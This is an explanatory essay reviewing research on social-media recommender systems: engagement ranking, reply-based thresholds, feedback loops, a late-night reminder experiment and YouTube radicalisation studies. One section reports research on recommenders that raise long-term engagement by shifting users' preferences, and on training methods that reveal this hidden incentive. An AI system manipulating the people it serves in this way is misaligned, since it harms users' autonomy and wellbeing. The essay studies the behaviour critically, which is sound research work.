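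Each participant then saw the twenty or so tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. For each tweet, participants reported how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also answered questions about hostility towards the opposing side and about their own feelings towards both sides.

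| Measure | Tweets | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | All | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author | Political | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | Political | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | All | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | Political | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | All | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | Political | −0.18 |

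The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. If the ratings followed a bell curve, +0.47 would mean that the average tweet the algorithm picked was angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. That is a substantial difference, while +0.06 is barely noticeable.

The last two rows show that, across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks to those in the chronological feed. Only the political tweets it picked were less welcome than those in the chronological feed, and the difference was modest. This evidence supports a narrower claim about unwanted posts than critics of engagement ranking often make.

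The algorithm's tweets left readers feeling more of all four emotions that Milli and colleagues measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had registered a prediction in advance that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. The algorithm seems to have favoured strong emotions of any kind, though anger was the main emotion among political tweets.

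These results are fairly robust, since the pattern was much the same when the researchers had GPT-4 rate the tweets instead. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey, and they may have become bored while judging twenty tweets in a row. The two feeds also differed in both how they ranked posts and which accounts the posts came from. The chronological feed held only posts from followed accounts, while the algorithm could add posts from strangers, and the study's averages don't show how much of the extra anger came from those added posts.

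### Ranking by the answers

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical feed this way. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten tweets with the most points. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked feed, and it made readers happier.

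It also had the side effect of showing participants fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounted for nearly all the reduction in partisanship. Most of the hostility it removed was aimed at the participants' own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The feed was more pleasant largely because participants heard less from people who disagreed with them. Their opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those they formed after reading the algorithm's tweets.

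This might be less of a problem on a real platform. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to promote. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible ratings, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, much of the hostility disappeared, and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side.

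### Are clicks more honest than answers?

There is a respectable case for ignoring the survey. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference, because people can easily say they want something they wouldn't choose. A person may tell a researcher that she wants civil debate and then spend the evening reading insults. On this view, her clicks are better evidence of what she enjoys than her answers, which describe the person she would like to be. Twitter's internal experiments lend this some support. According to Milli and colleagues, users spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed than with the chronological one.

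The audit only partly supports the argument. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, so predicted engagement carries some information about what people want.

Participants' answers about political tweets are harder to explain as attempts to impress a researcher. They were content to keep attacks on their opponents, whereas people hiding an embarrassing taste for hostility should have turned down hostile tweets of every kind. They also turned down tweets from the other side, so they weren't pretending to be open-minded.

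A simpler explanation is that people react to posts they would rather not have seen. Someone who replies to an attack on her political party may only want to defend the party, but her reply still trains the model to predict that she will reply to such posts, so the next one will score higher.

Neither a click nor an instant yes or no can establish what is good for the user. She might dislike reading her opponents' arguments but be glad, a month later, to have known about them. The evidence on time spent also comes from separate experiments, so we don't know whether the participants would have clicked on the tweets they rejected.

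The effect of ranking by stated preferences may also depend on the kind of preference. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which engagement ranking favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues looked at political groups and found that ranking by stated preferences favoured the user's own side more than engagement ranking did. People may prefer their own political side more by considered choice than by reflex, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the preference.

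### Can quick reactions stand in for considered ones?

Platforms rarely have survey answers about the posts they rank. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, suggest making better use of the reactions that platforms already predict. They argue that a user can like or repost something with one click, often without reading it, but has to read it and write something to reply to it or quote it. In a weighted sum, likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies and quotes at a fixed rate. With the 2023 weights, 27 likes counted as much as one reply, and with the August 2026 weights, ten are enough. A post that almost nobody will reply to can therefore still rank highly, as post A does.

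Li and Gao think this helps unreliable sources in particular. They studied 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election and could label about 2 per cent of them as linking either to a mainstream news outlet or to a site on a list of low-credibility sources. When they compared tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4 per cent of the replies, reposts and quotes on mainstream tweets, but only 33.0 per cent on low-credibility ones.

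Their remedy is a threshold. The software adds up the points that a post earns from predicted replies and quotes, which we can call R, and multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1:

new score = S × 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

Here θ is the threshold and s sets how sharply the rule takes effect around it. A post whose R is exactly at the threshold keeps half its score, and a post well above it keeps nearly all. With the August weights, R is 0.05 for post A and 0.15 for post B. If θ is 0.10 and s is 0.02, post A keeps 8 per cent of its score and falls to 0.019, while post B keeps 92 per cent and ends at 0.171. Post B ranks first again, and no number of likes would help post A much unless more people were also likely to answer it.

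### Testing the threshold in a simulation

Li and Gao could not change X's formula, so they built a simplified version of its recommender from the 2023 code. They trained a model on the election tweets to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes, and fed it 2,500 low-credibility tweets and 2,500 mainstream ones. The higher a tweet's score, the more simulated users saw it, and those users then reacted at roughly the predicted rates. The researchers ran each formula 100 times and kept everything else the same. In a separate check on labelled tweets, low-credibility tweets received 22.1 per cent of the simulated exposure under the ordinary formula, close to their 20.6 per cent share of real views.

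The threshold reduced low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by 3 to 8 per cent, depending on how high the researchers set it. Changing the weights was much less effective. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74.3 per cent helped low-credibility tweets relative to mainstream ones, and only 1.0 per cent achieved at least half the effect of the threshold. The most effective set put all the weight on quotes, which would produce a very different feed. The weights that X adopted in August made no significant difference and left the order of tweets almost unchanged. Pairs that swap places, like posts A and B, were therefore evidently uncommon in the simulation.

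Setting the weights for likes and reposts to zero achieved only 6.9 per cent of the threshold's effect, because likes and reposts contributed only a small part of a tweet's score. From the average predictions in the paper, I calculate that replies supplied about four-fifths of the score under the 2023 weights.

The same averages fit poorly with Li and Gao's explanation. Among tweets with equal engagement, extra likes and reposts raised the scores of low-credibility tweets by about 0.03 points, while the shortage of replies lowered them by about 0.6. Likes and reposts could in principle make up for missing replies, but on average they hardly did. Low-credibility tweets were also already behind on the real platform, where they averaged a third of the views that mainstream tweets got. The paper describes its threshold as narrowing a gap, but in this collection the threshold puts low-credibility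 tweets slightly further behind. That may well be desirable, but it doesn't explain why misinformation would spread faster than the truth.

Li and Gao also prove that any formula with a fixed exchange rate between quick and considered reactions ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. They conclude that a thorough search through the weights covers all such formulas. This is true of the order, but the simulation gives posts exposure in proportion to their scores. Squaring every score would keep the order but give the top posts a larger share of exposure, so the search was less complete than it appears.

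### From simulated users to real ones

The simulated users have no individual tastes, because the model makes the same predictions about a tweet for every reader, whereas X makes new predictions for each user. A simulation like this can compare formulas under its own assumptions, but it can't show what would appear in a real user's feed or whether that user would be glad to see it.

The finding that the threshold does not reduce the platform's engagement depends heavily on those assumptions. Expected engagement per view rose by 17 per cent at a middling threshold, but the researchers calculated this from the same predictions that ranked the tweets. They also count it as an advantage that the top 10 per cent of tweets stayed the same, because this leaves the best part of the feed undisturbed. But Milli and colleagues cite a finding that people view about 30 tweets per session, which is 2 per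 cent of the roughly 1,500 candidates that the 2023 system gathered for each feed. If the top tenth of one user's candidates also stayed the same, she might not notice the threshold.

Li and Gao also had a language model rate the claims in 400 of the tweets, and found that the threshold demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the rest. Tweets that X's volunteer fact-checkers had marked as misleading also relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets did. The threshold demotes tweets with a pattern of engagement that is more common among unreliable sources, which has little to do with whether a particular claim is true. Adding a small penalty from a program that reads the text pushed misleading tweets down, but with only 400 rated examples, the researchers offer this as a proof of concept.

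Giving replies more weight would probably do little about anger either. Replies take more effort than likes, but people make that effort as readily to argue as to give a thoughtful answer. In the election tweets, angry or disgusted language made almost no difference to the balance between replies and reposts. Twitter's algorithm was also already promoting angry tweets in February 2023. If its weights then resembled those Twitter published weeks later, it was counting a reply as worth 27 likes.

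Finally, nobody in the simulation changes what they post. Li and Gao expect their threshold to be harder to manipulate than the present score, because replies are hard to produce in bulk. But X's recent measures against manipulation suggest that replies are not hard to get. Its recent code includes checks for AI-written replies, according to Mick, and in November X added labels for posts that fish for replies. X's description of the label says that predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's ranking, though Mick could not confirm that this part was switched on.

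## How do feedback loops change what a system shows without anyone deciding it?

The probabilities in a ranking formula come from a model trained on users' past reactions to what the system showed them. When the system shows a user some items, she clicks on some and scrolls past others. The platform retrains the model on these reactions and uses it to choose what to show her next. In this feedback loop, the platform never records how she would have reacted to the items it didn't show her.

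### How an unlucky start can last

Suppose a user would click on 10 per cent of the videos in category A and 11 per cent of those in category B. The system starts without this information, so it shows her 100 videos from each. On average B gets one more click than A, but the difference is so small that, by chance, A gets more clicks a little over a third of the time.

If category A gets 12 clicks and category B gets 9, a system that always shows the category with more clicks will then show only A.

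| | A: shown | A: clicks | A: record | B: shown | B: clicks | B: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 100 of each | 100 | 12 | 12% | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| After 1,000 more videos | 1,100 | 112 | 10.2% | 100 | 9 | 9% |

A's record falls towards its true rate of 10 per cent, which is still above 9 per cent. B's record can't recover because the user never sees another B video. A loop like this tends to correct overestimates, because the system keeps showing whatever it overrates, but it leaves underestimates in place.

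The user clicks on one fewer video in every hundred, which nobody would notice. But if A is dieting videos and B is cookery, an early accident has filled her feed with dieting advice that she wanted slightly less than recipes.

The obvious remedy is to keep showing some B videos, which engineers call exploration, but this can be slow. If 20 of the 400 videos in a daily feed were B videos, the system would need four or five months to have a 95 per cent chance of ranking the two categories correctly. Real platforms learn faster because they pool data from millions of users, so lasting mistakes are probably more common for unusual tastes.

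### When reactions change the taste

The user's tastes stayed fixed in that example. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, examined what happens if her interests also move. In their simulation, her interest in each item is a number μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. She clicks on it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

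which is 50 per cent when μ is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1 and 95 per cent when it is 3. After a click, μ rises by a small step δ, and after a showing without a click it falls by δ. The average change per showing is therefore δ × (2p − 1). For a positive δ, that comes to +0.46δ when μ is 1, +0.91δ when it is 3 and −0.46δ when it is −1. A mild liking grows, and grows faster as it gets stronger, while a mild dislike deepens.

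Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They measure this distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in μ across all items. The degeneracy is weak if the distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may fall back below it, and strong if the distance eventually stays above any given limit.

They prove that strong degeneracy follows when steps are limited in size and, on average, push high interest up and low interest down by at least some fixed amount. Weak degeneracy essentially requires only a constant possibility of a step further out. Even an interest that nearly always drifts back to its starting point would qualify, though it might take longer than the age of the universe to exceed a large limit.

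The recommender affects how fast this happens. A system with a perfect model of the user's interests shows her the items she already likes most. She will probably click on them, and each click makes her like them more, so accuracy speeds up the drift. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues with 100 items, shown five at a time, every method except random choice soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Random recommendations also caused drift, but much more slowly.

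Exploration generally slows the drift because it spreads showings over more items. However, the perfect system stayed with the user's initial favourites when it had no randomness. Adding a little made the drift faster because the system then also showed items whose appeal grew more quickly. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift.

Adding new items at a steady rate also helps, because the system can then limit how often it shows any one item. With a fixed pool, it must show at least one item endlessly. In the simulations, steady growth in the pool stopped the drift for random choice and for two standard exploration methods, but not for the systems with perfect knowledge.

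The model covers a single user, leaves out friends and other media, and treats her interest in each item as independent of the rest. It also assumes the drift it studies, and nobody can observe μ in a real person. Jiang and colleagues also let "item" stand for a whole category. This weakens the case for a growing pool as a remedy, since a platform may receive millions of new videos a day but hardly any new subjects.

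The simulation is also less extreme than its description. The researchers wrote that interest in every item would go to infinity, but they drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, as it would be for about half the items, a click lowers interest, as if the user had had enough, and μ tends to return towards zero.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Some studies find that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while making consumption across all users more concentrated. Others find that individuals' choices narrow too. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the conflict in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They took real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated two more years with eight recommendation methods, each retrained monthly. For every choice, a simulated user picked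 from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose without the recommender.

The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person consumes all her items equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all her consumption goes to one of many items. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. Yet when the researchers followed users month by month, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. A study that compares heavy and light users of recommendations at one moment could therefore find more diversity among the heavy users, even though each group's individual diversity is falling over time.

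But the adoption rates included zero, at which the simulated users ignored the recommender, so recommendations can't be the only cause of the decline. Users who chose for themselves drew 40 per cent of their options from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from popular items, which creates a loop without any recommender. The measure may also rise because histories get longer. A shopper who has bought five things once each scores 0, and her score can only rise.

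The evidence on collective diversity is better, because the recommender visibly changed it. With a method called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases combined was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. As the adoption rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, purchases of coffee, already the most popular item, rose by 36 per cent, while those of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. The effect seems to vary by catalogue, since the changes on Last.fm were small. There, a simple method that recommends items similar to past choices spread listening more widely.

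### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a feedback loop with real users. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, wanted to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, that told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

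The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder clips. It removed the bonus once one clip had appeared in the user's feed, so each treated user received at most one boosted clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 from the control group.

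During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time on it overall. Only 18.5 per cent of the treatment group had received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group, so the effect on those who saw one because of the bonus must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that these users spent 93 per cent more time on the app late at night and 13.5 per cent more overall. For someone who spends the platform's typical 1.8 hours a day on the app, a 13.5 per cent increase is about another quarter of an hour. The reminder was one short clip, and the researchers describe the effects as unusually large for such a small change.

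The bonus ended with the campaign, but the difference between the groups did not. The researchers' weekly calculation, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself, shows how it faded:

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| Week 1 after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| Week 4 after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| Week 6 after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
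| Week 8 after | +3.60% | No clear difference |

The late-night result is firmer than the one for total use, where several weekly figures are only just distinguishable from chance. Two checks support the experiment. Users who stayed off the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control. The reminders may also have worked for some people. Among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treatment group, though this could easily be chance.

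### How the campaign may have retrained the recommender

According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had a problem much like that of the system that stopped showing category B. It underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it seldom showed them any and collected little data that could correct the error. The bonus led it to show these users celebrity videos, and their reactions provided that data. The researchers call this "forced exploration".

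Their model adds a reason why ordinary use would not have corrected the error. Changing a recommendation policy has costs, so the platform acts only if the evidence moves its estimate far enough:

ω × |θ − m| > Δ

Here θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit the user best, m is the system's current estimate of that share, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new evidence. Δ is the smallest change worth making. Suppose θ is 6 per cent, m is 2 per cent and Δ is one percentage point. If an ordinary week's data has a weight of 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.4 points, which is less than Δ, so the feed doesn't change. If the campaign's data has a weight of 0.5, the estimate moves by two points, and the system doubles the share of celebrity videos to 4 per cent and keeps it there after the bonus has gone.

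In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9 per cent larger share of the treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5 per cent larger share, while the shares for books and cars were smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most. Luo and colleagues argue that a merely persuasive or novel clip would have had a briefer effect and would not have changed the feed in this way.

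This is good evidence that the recommendations changed, but weaker evidence of why. The share of celebrity entertainment, the taste that the campaign supposedly uncovered, rose by only 0.6 per cent. People may also watch more games and anime at two in the morning than at noon, so staying up later could change the mix by itself. The researchers expected the strongest response from users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The averages fit that prediction, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

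Random assignment establishes that the campaign increased use, but it cannot separate the effect of retraining from that of, say, a new habit of staying up. To separate them, the platform would have had to keep the campaign's data out of the retraining for some of the treated users.

### A better match or a defeated health measure?

On the first reading, the campaign corrected an error. Users had been missing videos they liked, and they watched more once the system detected those preferences. In nearly every category, treated users also became more likely to watch a recommended video, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a sign of better matching.

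On the second, a measure meant to get people to bed kept them up instead, and the effect lasted two months. Luo and colleagues accept this too, and call the result an "algorithmic nudge reversal".

Both descriptions can be true, because a feed that matches someone's tastes more closely is harder to stop watching late at night. But the first doesn't show that users were better off. The researchers assumed that people watch more when the match improves, so their model counts extra viewing as a sign of a better match even if the viewer later regrets it. The study has no data on sleep or on how users felt. The campaign failed by its own standard, which was less late-night use.

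### Can a system gain by changing its users?

Luo and colleagues describe the recommender as detecting tastes that users already had. More worryingly, a system could score better by giving users new tastes.

Suppose a user who sees 100 videos a day clicks on ten when they are varied news. When they promote a single conspiracy theory, she clicks on only six a day for the first ten days, then on 15 a day once the theory has caught her interest. A system trained to maximise today's clicks shows her the varied news, because it gets four more clicks. A system trained to maximise total clicks over 30 days shows her the theory, which gets 60 + 300 = 360 clicks against 300 for the news and pulls ahead after day 18. This can happen even if the engineers wanted only more clicks over the month and never intended to make her a conspiracy theorist.

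Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training on a single day's clicks may not rule this out. They consider a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because the predictions get better or because the users become more predictable. They call the incentive to make users more predictable "hidden" if the system behaves as though it did not exist, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

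In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two actions. One of them, investing, cost half a point immediately but brought a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the program only on the current round's points, so it should have learned not to invest, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to invest had higher scores when they were compared, so they multiplied. Many of the resulting programs invested, although the points for each action had not changed.

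Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender, where population-based training improved predictions sooner but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Moving copies of the recommender between different groups of simulated readers did not work well here, though it had largely fixed the problem in simpler tests. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so they showed that a training method can increase it, but not how much drift there is in real life.

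Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied systems designed to maximise long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for example because there is more content for them. In a simulation with such tastes, a recommender trained on long-term engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. When the researchers valued the same choices by users' initial preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. The long-term system had produced highly engaged users, but its recommendations were worthless by the preferences those users started with.

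A penalty for moving users away from their original preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations, largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement to 5.28, which would be a considerable loss for a business that depends on engagement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the incentive would appear, and that real platforms may not resemble it.

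### Has this happened on a real platform?

Nobody has yet demonstrated that a deployed recommender increases engagement by changing what users want. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The conditions for it are plausible, however, because YouTube and Meta have both worked on training recommenders with reinforcement learning, the usual way to pursue long-term engagement.

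Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) explain why evidence of feedback loops is hard to collect in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*. A complete loop needs three causal links: what people engage with changes what they see, what they see changes what they think, and what they think changes what they engage with. Researchers have found each link in some setting. For instance, bots that watch weight-loss videos get more of them, and Facebook once changed the emotions people expressed in their posts by altering their feeds. But the effects are often small, and the studies measure different things, so together they do not demonstrate a complete loop. Stray and colleagues also expect real loops to level off because people have limited time and listen to friends and family too, whereas some models let interest grow without end.

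The sleep-reminder experiment adds strong evidence that a brief change in exposure can alter real feeds for weeks. It doesn't show whether users' tastes changed, because nobody asked them what they wanted before and after, and the researchers' model holds tastes constant.

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers, describes a model much like that of Jiang and colleagues, in which even a slight tendency to drift towards recommended items makes the feed ever more concentrated. The researchers then ran a test on a large video platform, lowering the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently been seeing a lot of them. Overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. If the recommender had increased engagement by making these users want such videos, showing fewer should have reduced it,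 at least at first. The result fits better with the feed having shown them more of these videos than they wanted.

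## How much is due to the algorithm and how much to the users?

The Facebook researchers' test suggests that a feed can show people more of something than they want. Critics have long made a similar accusation about YouTube, saying that its recommender leads people with ordinary political views towards extremist videos they would never have looked for. The rival explanation is supply and demand: some people want extremist videos, others are happy to make them, and they find each other on YouTube.

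Suppose a man watches ten extremist videos a month and reaches every one through a recommendation. If he would otherwise have found ten through search engines and links from friends, the recommender added nothing. If he would have found two, it added eight, and if he would have found fifteen, it reduced his viewing by five. His clicks are the same in all three cases, so counting them can't distinguish the cases. We would need to know what he would have watched that month without the recommender, which we can't observe because he used it.

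### Following the recommendations

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) covers 330,925 videos from 349 channels. The researchers sorted the channels into ordinary media and three other groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ, the "Alt-lite" flirted with white nationalist ideas while denying any allegiance to them, and the "Alt-right" promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. In 72 million comments, the researchers found that many people who at first commented only on the milder channels later commented on Alt-right ones.

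They also simulated a viewer with no history who followed five recommendations at random. At the time, YouTube recommended channels as well as videos. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer came across an Alt-right channel about 4 per cent of the time through channel recommendations and about 0.05 per cent of the time through video recommendations. Even the second figure is probably too high, because more than three-quarters of video recommendations led to channels outside the collection, and the simulation left these out.

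The comments are good evidence that some viewers moved towards extreme channels, but they don't show what led them there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues accepted this, and warned that personalised recommendations might look completely different.

### What real viewers watched

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, when the accusations arose. They reasoned that if the recommender were to blame, viewers should mostly arrive at far-right videos from other YouTube videos, and should watch more of them as a session went on. They found neither pattern. Another video came immediately before 36 per cent of far-right views, compared with 40 per cent of views of mainstream left-leaning channels, while 41 per cent of far-right views followed a visit to an outside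 website. Regular viewers of far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites.

However, the recommender's share could be higher than 36 per cent, because a further 8 per cent of far-right views came from YouTube's homepage, which the recommender also fills. The mix of videos people watch could also change slowly over months, even if it stays steady within each session. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 per cent over the four years. The records can't be used to tell why, because they include only the videos people chose and not the ones they declined.

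In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the recommendations shown to 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. They counted a "rabbit hole" only when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and was not subscribed to any channel of that type. These made up 0.01 per cent of all video visits. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of the views of extremist videos.

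The same events happened to 3 per cent of participants, which would mean millions of people if the rate held across the United States. The definition also excludes existing subscribers, some of whom may have found their channels through recommendations years earlier. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, and claimed to have halved the time people spent watching "borderline" videos that it recommended. Chen and colleagues note that the most susceptible viewers may already have been radicalised by then.

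### Why bots and people gave different answers

Suppose one recommendation in 20 is extreme. A bot that clicks at random has a 40 per cent chance of opening at least one extreme video in ten clicks. A viewer who is a fiftieth as likely to pick the extreme video as any other has a 1 per cent chance, while an enthusiast who is 50 times as likely to pick it will almost certainly open one. The bot samples YouTube's recommendations fairly, but it doesn't show what either viewer would watch. Because the same recommendations affect people differently, no single percentage can express how much of extreme viewing is "due to the algorithm".

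*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) reproduced the disagreement in a simulation. Its recommender suggested items that similar users had consumed, across five topics from far left to far right. When simulated users began with a far-right item and clicked at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent in 20 steps. When users followed their own preferences, they consumed less extreme content on average than they would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Extreme items appealed to few users, so most declined them and the system offered them less often. Both kinds of study could therefore be right. But the simulated preferences never change, so the simulation can't show whether watching extreme videos creates a taste for them.

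Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) argue in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that studies using bots without a viewing history may also underestimate how often YouTube leads people to extreme videos, because these bots never set off the feedback loop that a real viewer's choices would. They recommend training bots on a viewing history first.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared YouTube's recommendations with what real users chose to watch. They selected 125 viewing histories, most of them from viewers of far-right channels, and had four bot accounts watch the first 60 videos of each. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real user's history. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation beside each video, one followed a random recommendation from the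 same list, and one followed a random recommendation from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90 videos.

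This experiment is the best evidence that YouTube, at least since 2019, doesn't generally push people towards extremes. But the real viewers also saw recommendations, and may have clicked on the most partisan ones. The experiment compares choosing among recommendations with following them automatically, so it doesn't show what people would watch without recommendations. Earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped the viewers' tastes before the experiment began.

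### Other people's demand, and supply

A viewer's own history can't fully explain what YouTube recommends. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots with no viewing history through YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. The recommendations favoured YouTube's own creators over newspapers and radio stations, and made far-left and far-right politicians disproportionately visible. The ranking could still reflect what other viewers watched, or how many videos each party uploaded.

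Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) studied the supply of videos directly in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed Americans twice, a year apart, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. Fifty-two people with enough viewing data had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. The channels this group favoured used about 40 per cent more angry language than those favoured by people whose views had been stable. Their analysis over time suggests that what channels produce mainly drives what people watch, although in the group of 52, viewers' appetite for anger also influenced producers.

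The group had only 52 people. The videos they watched contained 31 per cent less anger in the last quarter of the year than in the first, even though their views had become more extreme.

Demand for low-quality material also exists where no algorithm ranks posts. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examined more than 10 million posts with news links on seven social networks. The same user's posts got about 7 per cent more likes and reshares when they linked to the lowest-quality sites than when they linked to the highest-quality ones. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts chronologically. Engagement-based ranking could enlarge this advantage, but it can't be the only cause.

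### Switching the ranking off, and on

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to individual tweets. Other experiments change the feed itself for weeks and then measure people's opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time engaging with the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

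Those experiments removed ranking from the feeds of people who already had it. On X, Gauthier and colleagues could also test the effect of adding ranking, because about a quarter of their participants were using the chronological feed when the study began. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study.

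| Result after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Ranking switched on | Ranked throughout | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican issues among the person's priorities (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
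| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The first two columns of results can be fairly compared with each other, as can the last two, because switching was randomly assigned within each pair of columns. Switching ranking on changed all five measures. It made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index combining every question about policy and current events, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. Ranking had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on how warmly people felt towards each party.

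Switching ranking off changed the index by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group that began with ranking was three times as large as the other, so a reversal of 0.12 would have been easy to detect.

### The accounts people kept

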